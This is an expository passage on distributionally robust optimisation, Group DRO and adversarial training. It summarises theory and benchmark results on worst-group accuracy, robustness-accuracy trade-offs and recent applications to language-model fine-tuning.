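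Hu and colleagues prove that the rankings agree for every $f$-divergence ball as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Training normally uses a surrogate loss, and DRO and ERM can then give different models. But for models with a single real-valued output, they show that any stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts relatively more emphasis on high-loss examples, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. Under mild conditions, training with the steeper loss still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, and it is more sensitive to outliers.

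This objection only partly applies to regression, where training and testing can use the same loss, although outliers remain a problem. It also does not apply to every ambiguity set. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of the 0–1 loss and an adversary that can reweight examples individually, and they propose restricting the adversary to structured shifts. For example, an adversary that must reweight whole hospitals cannot add weight to just the mistakes within each one. Under this restriction, the worst case is 30% for the first diagnostic model and 50% for the second, so the choice of model does change.

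### Moving the examples

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can result from moving the training data by an average distance of at most $\rho$. Unlike a divergence ball, it includes inputs that never occurred in training, such as slightly blurred versions of the training photographs. Hanselle and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small radii:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(f) \approx \hat R_n(f) + \rho\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left\lVert\nabla_x \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\right\rVert.$$

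The second term penalises models whose loss changes quickly with the input. For linear regression, it is $2\rho$ times the length of the weight vector times the average absolute error, so it resembles weight decay but weakens as the fit improves. In practice, training algorithms usually move each input separately within a fixed distance, which is a form of adversarial training.

The radius is hard to choose. Li and colleagues' bound for ERM contains a term proportional to the distance between $P$ and $Q$. In their DRO bound, this distance is replaced by the distance from $Q$ to the nearest distribution in the ball, which is zero once the ball includes $Q$. But the DRO bound also has a penalty that grows with the radius.

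Their example for ERM can illustrate the cost. In it, the loss is $|1 - az|$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and ERM picks $a = 1$, which has a test loss of 2 when $z$ moves from 1 to 3. If $z$ can be any real number, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ is

$$(1 - a) + ra.$$

For $r < 1$ this is lowest at $a = 1$, so DRO gives the same solution as ERM. For $r > 1$ it is lowest at $a = 0$, which has a loss of 1 whatever $z$ is. With the correct radius of 2, DRO therefore halves the test loss but no longer fits the training data perfectly. It does not select $a = 1/3$, which would have had zero test loss, because the ball also includes a shift to $z = -1$, where $a = 1/3$ has a loss of 4/3.

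Li and colleagues conclude that DRO is better when one knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction. They find that robust satisficing can have a tighter bound when the direction is known but the distance is badly underestimated. Robust satisficing takes a target loss instead of a radius, and limits how fast the loss can rise above that target as the distribution moves away from the training data.

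### Group DRO

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, uses an ambiguity set of all mixtures of known training groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the highest value always occurs when one group has all the weight. The objective is therefore

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f),$$

where $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$. Training needs a group label for every example, but the model does not use the labels when it makes predictions.

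The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights. At each step it computes the average loss $\hat R_g$ for each group on a small batch, updates the weights, and then updates the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \hat R_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta \hat R_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta \hat R_g.$$

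Here $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Suppose two groups start with equal weight, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and $\eta = 0.01$. The ratio of the harder group's weight to the easier group's grows by a factor of $e^{0.008}$ at each step. The harder group has 69% of the weight after 100 steps and 98% after 500. In a real run, the extra weight lowers the harder group's loss, and its weight starts to fall once the other group has a higher loss.

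Because the updates multiply, the weights reflect the whole history of training, not just the latest batch. This helps when a group is small. Hanselle and colleagues calculate that the 56 waterbirds on land are missing from about a fifth of batches of 128 images. A version that computed the weights from each batch alone put too much weight on the other groups when these waterbirds were missing, and its worst-group accuracy was up to about two points lower.

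Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, with three kinds of regularisation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
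| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard settings, Group DRO had almost no effect on CelebA and MultiNLI. ERM and Group DRO both fitted nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero on every group, and a model with zero loss on every group minimises both the average and the worst-group loss. This is consistent with the theorem that reweighting converges to the same model as ERM. On Waterbirds, however, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy, but by less than with stronger regularisation.

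To stop the networks from fitting all the training data, Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The model then had to make some training errors, and the objective determined which groups had them. On Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while Group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this difference remained on new images. For BERT, only early stopping helped, and stronger weight decay did not.

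Even with strong weight decay, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The largest group has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56, so the smallest group's adjustment is about eight times as large.

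### The same model from a different mixture

Another objection is that Group DRO may only be an indirect way of choosing group weights. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Slowik and Bottou, 2021) studies how DRO relates to data curation. Hanselle and colleagues summarise its result as showing that calibrated DRO is equivalent to ERM on a reweighted mixture. Calibration here means correcting each group's risk for how hard the group is.

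At a worst-case solution where several groups share the highest risk, some weighted average of their gradients is zero. The same condition holds at a minimum of the risk averaged with those weights, so if the risks are convex, ERM with those weights gives the same model.

For example, suppose the model is a single number $a$ with squared loss, and the right answer is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. If 90% of examples come from group 1, ERM gives $a = 0.1$, with a loss of 0.01 on group 1 and 0.81 on group 2. Group DRO gives $a = 0.5$, with a loss of 0.25 on each group. ERM on an equal mixture of the two groups gives the same result.

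But equal weights are not always right. Suppose noise adds 0.5 to group 2's loss regardless of the model. The two losses are now equal at $a = 0.75$, which is the ERM solution for a mixture with 75% of examples from group 2. The weights depend on losses that become known only during training, so a method that finds them is useful. Calibration also matters, because group DRO has raised group 1's loss from 0.25 to 0.56 in response to noise in group 2 that no model can remove. Subtracting 0.5 from group 2's loss brings the solution back to $a = 0.5$, but in practice one would have to estimate how much the noise adds.

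Without convexity, there may be no mixture of the hospitals on which ERM picks the model with the lowest worst-case error. Suppose a third diagnostic model makes no errors where the second gets 50% wrong, and gets 50% wrong where the second makes none. A worst-case objective still picks the first model, which gets 30% wrong at every hospital. But on any mixture, either the second or the third model has an average error of 25% or less, so ERM never picks the first. For neural networks, a Group DRO solution is in general only a stationary point of some weighted risk and need not minimise it.

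In practice, simple group weights often do about as well as Group DRO. When Hanselle and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with one fixed recipe, worst-group accuracy averaged 76.6% for ERM, 80.6% for equal group weights, and between 79.7% and 81.4% for different versions of Group DRO. With only three runs per method, the differences between equal weights and Group DRO are too small to rank them.

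### How many domains suffice

Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, but a new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. Dwork and colleagues ask how many training domains a learner needs before it is likely to do well on new ones. They assume that training and new domains are drawn at random from the same distribution over domains, and that some model in the class has an error of at most $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. The learner must find a model whose error is at most $\tau$ on all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of new domains.

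The number of domains needed depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can split in every possible way. For each subset of such a set, the class contains a model with error below $\tau - \alpha$ on the domains in the subset and above $\tau$ on the others. The definition resembles that of the VC dimension, with domains in place of data points and success or failure in place of labels. Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of domains that match up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm behind the upper bound minimises the highest empirical error over the training domains.

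For a class of VC dimension $d$, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order $d\ln(1/\alpha)$, so a class that can be learned from i.i.d. examples can also generalise across domains. The domain shattering dimension can be far smaller than this bound. It is 0 if every model in the class has an error below $\tau$ on every domain, and 1 if the domains are all similar enough under a modified version of the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues used.

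This result still assumes i.i.d. sampling, but of domains instead of examples. Records from ten hospitals count as ten draws, however many patients each hospital has. The guarantee also allows a fraction $\gamma$ of domains to fail, so it does not cover the worst possible hospital.

### Three choices behind a robust objective

Hanselle and colleagues describe robust learning methods by three choices. The first is a reference distribution, which may be the training data or an altered version of it. Mixup, for instance, replaces training examples with weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels. The second is the ambiguity set, a set of distributions around the reference. The third is whether to minimise the highest risk in that set, which is the pessimistic choice, or the lowest, which is the optimistic one. ERM takes the training data as its reference and a ball of radius zero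 as its ambiguity set, so the highest and lowest risks are the same.

The choice between a pessimistic and an optimistic objective matters because an example with a high loss may be rare or mislabelled. A pessimistic objective gives the example more weight, which helps if it is rare but does harm if it is mislabelled. An optimistic objective gives it less weight.

Some combinations are redundant. For linear least squares, Hanselle and colleagues prove that Mixup does not change the solution and that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is the same as weight decay. They also use small constructed examples to show that Mixup is no longer redundant with cross-entropy loss or with a model that is nonlinear in the input.

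The vision experiment trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Each method's settings were chosen either on clean images or on other groups of corruptions. The reward-modelling experiment trained a model to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The training comparisons were about helpfulness and the test comparisons were about harmlessness. For this experiment, the settings in the table were chosen on helpfulness data. All figures are errors in per cent.

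| Method | Corrupted images, settings from clean images | Corrupted images, settings from other corruptions | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 46.1 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 40.1 |
| KL reweighting of examples | 26.0 | 25.3 | 49.2 |

KL reweighting did no better than ERM, as the theorems of Hu and colleagues would suggest for classification. Wasserstein DRO was the best single method on the images overall. In a comparison across combinations of methods, it lowered the error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast and 2.6 points on foggy ones.

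Combining methods further reduced the error on corrupted images, to 14.8%, when the settings were chosen using other corruptions. On the harmlessness comparisons, the best combination had an error of 32.1%, but Hanselle and colleagues needed some harmlessness data to find it. With only helpfulness data, they chose a combination with an error of 47.4%, barely better than guessing, so having more objectives to choose from helped little without information about $Q$.

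### Worst-case objectives for language models

In 2026 several research teams applied these objectives to the later stages of language-model training. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their method groups problems without human labels, according to how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and moves them between groups as the model improves. It then gives more weight to groups with high loss, using exponential weights like those in Group DRO. A second method does not reweight the groups but gives harder ones more attempts, while keeping the average number of attempts per problem fixed.

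The table compares both methods with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm that treats all problems alike. It shows the percentage of test problems on which at least one of eight attempts was correct, for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Parameters | GRPO | More weight on hard groups | More attempts on hard groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
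| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These results are averages at the best checkpoint of each run, so they show that the worst-case objective helped direct effort, but not that it protected any particular group. Panaganti and colleagues measured the worst group in a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy on a single attempt rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%.

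Jin and colleagues apply divergence balls within a model's answers. They split each answer at tokens to which the model assigned low probability, since these often mark the start of a new reasoning step, and give more weight to spans with high loss. Compared with a baseline that used reinforcement learning to reward individual tokens, the chi-squared version raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 73.2% to 78.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 18.0% to 22.4% on harder competition problems, and training took 16% longer. When they trained and tested on the same grade-school dataset, the gain disappeared (79.8%, compared with 80.2% for the baseline). Each figure comes from a single training run.

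Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They use separate ambiguity sets for the proportions of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preference labels. For labels, the adversary may flip a fraction $\rho$ of them. Ordinary DPO keeps lowering its loss by widening the margin between the preferred and the rejected response without limit. With $\rho$ between 0 and ½, the best margin is finite:

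$$\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

which is about 2.9 for $\rho = 0.05$.

On data in which the groups, prompts and preferences had all shifted, a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.4% with DPO and 79.9% with all three ambiguity sets. Robustness to group proportions alone gave 76.1%. Robustness to changes in the prompts alone, which the method achieves by perturbing the numerical representation of each prompt, gave 79.7% and so accounted for nearly all of the gain.

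### What a worst-group gain measures

Worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret than average accuracy because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined this problem in automatic searches for better prompts, which don't change the training objective but were evaluated with the same measure. On each benchmark, they compared a starting prompt with 20 to 36 alternatives using Gemma 3 12B. They calculated each group's accuracy as the average of its accuracies on the two classes.

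Picking the best of many prompts produces an apparent gain even if none of them is better than the starting prompt. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, but chance alone would give an average gain of 2.7 points. On MultiNLI the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so at least some of that improvement was real.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. On a benchmark of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, initially the language with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on German fell slightly, within the noise, and German became the lowest. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend also reporting the gain on the initially worst group.

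The number of groups also affects whether a gain is significant. On MultiNLI, 17 of the 22 prompts found by automatic search gave a significant gain on the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the same examples into ten groups, typically none of the prompts gave a significant worst-group gain, because each group had only a tenth of the data.

Four prompts significantly improved performance on the initially worst group, two for Amharic and two for a genre of MultiNLI. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over to either model, and each MultiNLI prompt significantly lowered accuracy on that genre on at least one of the two models.

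## How does adversarial training modify the objective, and what does it cost?

A small, deliberately chosen change to an image, often one that a person wouldn't notice, can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. ERM gives little protection, because such images can be so rare under $P$ that errors on them hardly affect $R_P$.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

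$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right].$$

The set $S$ contains the permitted changes to an input. For images, it usually contains every change that moves each colour value of each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The expectation is the model's adversarial risk, which equals the ordinary risk if $S$ contains only the zero change.

The inner maximisation problem is to attack a fixed model by finding the change that raises its loss the most. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. Adversarial training solves both approximately, replacing the expectation with the average over the training examples.

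### The exact solution for a linear classifier

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of $w\cdot x + b$. The margin of an example is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. A change $\delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\delta$ to the margin. If the adversary can change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Coordinate $i$ then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the worst-case margin is

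$$y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ERM with this reduced margin in the loss. It resembles a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, but the penalty is inside the loss, so it has little effect on examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin.

The sum can be large even when every weight is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each has a weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$, the adversary can lower the margin by 0.96. A model with a single nonzero weight of 0.55 has a weight vector of the same length, but the adversary can lower its margin by only 0.017. Weight decay penalises the two models equally, but adversarial training favours the one that relies on a single strong feature.

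### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network, the inner problem has no such formula. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\right)\right).$$

Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each value's total change from the original to $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within the permitted range. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Each update therefore requires about eight gradient computations instead of one.

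Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth losses, because it implies that the gradient at an exact solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate solutions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

An attack that takes a single large step needs less computation than PGD, but it did not work as a substitute. When $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained on this attack learned to resist the narrow range of images it produces but remained defenceless against PGD. Training against PGD also failed for small networks, which ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave them good accuracy.

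PGD might miss the worst permitted change to an input. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely with no outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, but doesn't prove it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's exact robust accuracy, its accuracy under the worst permitted changes, is NP-hard in general. Published figures for robust accuracy are usually upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower.

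In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% on unaltered images. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, their adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. A network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on unaltered digits but 6.4% under even a single-step attack.

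### Which distributions the objective covers

A Wasserstein ball usually limits the average distance that the data move. Adversarial risk corresponds to a stricter version, the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball, in which no example may move more than $\varepsilon$. If labels stay fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\right] = \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} R_Q(f).$$

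The two sides are equal because the limit applies to each example separately, so the worst distribution in the ball is the one in which every example has moved to its own worst position. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and shows that the worst-case risk is at least as high over a ball that limits the average distance instead. Suppose a classifier is right on ten examples, each 0.5 from its decision boundary. If no example may move more than 0.1, the error stays at zero. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, the adversary can move two examples by 0.5 each, leave the other eight in place, and raise the error to 20%.

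Adversarial training therefore minimises an upper bound on $R_Q$ for every $Q$ in the stricter ball. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies this to training data that an attacker has altered. If the attacker moved each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the clean distribution lies in the ball around the altered one, so the adversarial risk on the altered data is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the clean data.

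The ball doesn't contain most of the shifts that make spurious features fail. Putting a cow on a beach changes many colour values by far more than 8 out of 255. Even turning one red pixel yellow raises its green value from 0 to 255, so the usual image adversary could not produce Aaronson and colleagues' yellow-pixel photographs.

### Why ERM's guarantee does not carry over

The original argument still works for a finite class. With the 0–1 loss, each example's worst loss within the permitted set is 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound still apply. The argument for infinite classes fails because the VC dimension is based on the labellings that a class can produce on the sample points, but the adversarial loss on an example depends on the model's predictions at every permitted point around it.

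Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, turn this difference into a counterexample. Their construction uses $3m$ points, all with positive labels and far enough apart that their permitted sets don't overlap. For every choice of $m$ of these points, the class contains one model that predicts "positive" everywhere except at a single input near each chosen point. No two models share any of these exceptions. The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because if two inputs are exceptions of the same model, every model labels them alike, and otherwise no model labels both negative.

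Suppose the data come only from $2m$ of the points, and one model has no exceptions near any of them, so its adversarial risk is zero. After $m$ training examples, the learner has seen at most half of these points. It has to choose a model with $m$ vulnerable points. It can avoid the points it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others occur in the data. On average, at least $m/2$ of the vulnerable points are among the $2m$ in the data, which gives an adversarial risk of at least 25%.

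Minimising the empirical adversarial risk fails in this example, and so does every other method that must choose a model from the class. Always predicting "positive" would be perfect, but that rule is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every $m$ into a single class of VC dimension at most 1 for which no sample size is enough for all distributions.

A learner that may output a model outside the class can learn robustly whenever the class has finite VC dimension. The method of Montasser and colleagues minimises the adversarial risk on many small subsets of the training data and combines the models by majority vote. Assuming that some model in the class has zero adversarial risk, the method chooses the subsets so that the vote is right on every permitted change to every training example. A small number of training examples determines the vote, which limits overfitting.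 The bound on the number of training examples needed can be exponential in the VC dimension, though it is much smaller for linear classifiers.

The counterexample is artificial, and minimising the empirical adversarial risk does work if the class of adversarial losses has finite VC dimension. But a low VC dimension for the models does not guarantee this. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) concludes that robust learning has to go beyond both ERM and uniform convergence.

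### The need for more data

Robust learning can also need far more examples when the model class is simple. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and Gaussian noise around each. They set the noise so that one training example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%. Bringing the error under attack below 1%, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

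The formula for linear classifiers shows why. Let $d = 10{,}000$, let each coordinate of $\theta$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. If the weight vector is one training example multiplied by its label, the margin on new examples averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise, and the absolute weights add up to about 41,000. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can therefore lower the margin by about 20,000, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise, so the absolute weights add up to only about 10,000. The same attack then lowers the margin by about 5,000, and the classifier is still almost always right.

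The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. If every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and the adversary can move it by less than 1, rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes the attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is then enough again, although linear classifiers without rounding still need many more. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, which may explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10. In Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a network classified essentially every training image correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images.

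The additional examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the same Gaussian model. The unlabelled points reveal the line through the two means, and the labelled example shows which mean belongs to which class.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable even with unlimited data. In their example, one strong feature equals the label $y$ ($+1$ or $-1$) 95% of the time, and many weak features each have a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary with $\varepsilon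 = 0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time, but it can barely affect the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right on at most 19% of attacked examples, while one that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% with or without an attack.

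After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so no classifier can get both right. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked examples and the second makes up 5% of unaltered ones. The factor of 19 is the ratio of these two shares, and it means that giving up one point of ordinary accuracy can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

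In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error of any classifier into its natural error, the share of unaltered examples it gets wrong, and its boundary error, the share it gets right but an adversary can flip. In their example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches after every interval of length $\varepsilon$. The perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a switch, so an adversary can flip every prediction and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

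Their training method, TRADES, replaces the two errors with smooth losses. For a two-class model with score $f(x)$ and a surrogate loss $\phi$ that falls as its argument rises, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(x)\,y) + \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\left(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary surrogate risk. The second uses no label and penalises changes in the model's prediction near $x$. The solution is close to that of ERM when $\lambda$ is large and moves towards a constant prediction when $\lambda$ is small. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for earlier defences in the same setting.

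Both examples have classes that overlap or lie very close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the classes in four image datasets were mostly well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while the usual attack changes values by at most 0.031. The exceptions in the other three datasets were a few duplicate or noisy images. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to $r$. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

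However, finding that classes are separated in a sample is only weak evidence that they are separated in the whole distribution. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, two points with different labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, so a sample would look well separated even though no accurate classifier is robust to changes of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing where each class lies, which can't be determined from a finite sample.

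Their experiments provide more direct support, because networks trained with three robust methods, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout narrowed the gap for two of these methods and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy. At least part of the loss in accuracy is therefore a failure to generalise, as Schmidt and colleagues' results would suggest. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

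Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they trained on few MNIST images, apparently by acting as data augmentation. As they added images, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced accuracy. If too little data were the whole explanation for this drop in accuracy, the drop should shrink as datasets grow, but it grew over the range they tested. It could still shrink with far more data than these benchmarks contain.

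### How much accuracy published models lose

Papers on robust training rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected baselines for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The baselines include the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture, and the best accuracy known by the year each robust model appeared. They also include the best accuracy, the median, and the median of the ten best on leaderboards for ordinary models.

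The table gives average accuracies in per cent and average gaps in percentage points. In the second CIFAR-10 row, the limit applies to the total Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each value.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Unaltered images | Under attack | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
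| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best model often has a different and stronger architecture. Comparing similar architectures removes about a third of the gap in the first row. But 94 of the 184 architecture matches are only approximate, and one of them looks wrong. The baseline for the most robust CIFAR-100 model is 95.34%, which is a related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is therefore the better guide for CIFAR-100, although it covers only ten models there. About a quarter of the robust models in the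 first and third rows used extra training data, so even an exact match in architecture may understate the accuracy lost.

The most robust model in the first row scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. On unaltered images, it is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model but 6.3 points above the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, it is 29.5 points above that network. Larger networks, more data and better methods have thus improved both kinds of accuracy. The gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered images remains much larger on harder tasks. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 models average 74.9%, compared with 96.1% for the best ordinary model.

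Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models using ERM, six kinds of adversarial training and several methods that train on random changes to inputs. Adversarial training improved accuracy under both worst-case and random changes, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs and widened the gap between training and test performance. Training on random changes preserved more accuracy on unaltered inputs but gave less protection against worst-case changes.

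Rankings of robust models also depend on the chosen $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ImageNet models at different values of $\varepsilon$, and every model moved by at least two places in the ranking.

### Robustness from larger training sets

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on more images makes models robust without adversarial training. It compared 36 image classifiers, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks changed images visibly, using methods such as coloured geometric masks, blur and artistic styles. The changes had no size limit and were made without access to the model. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change.

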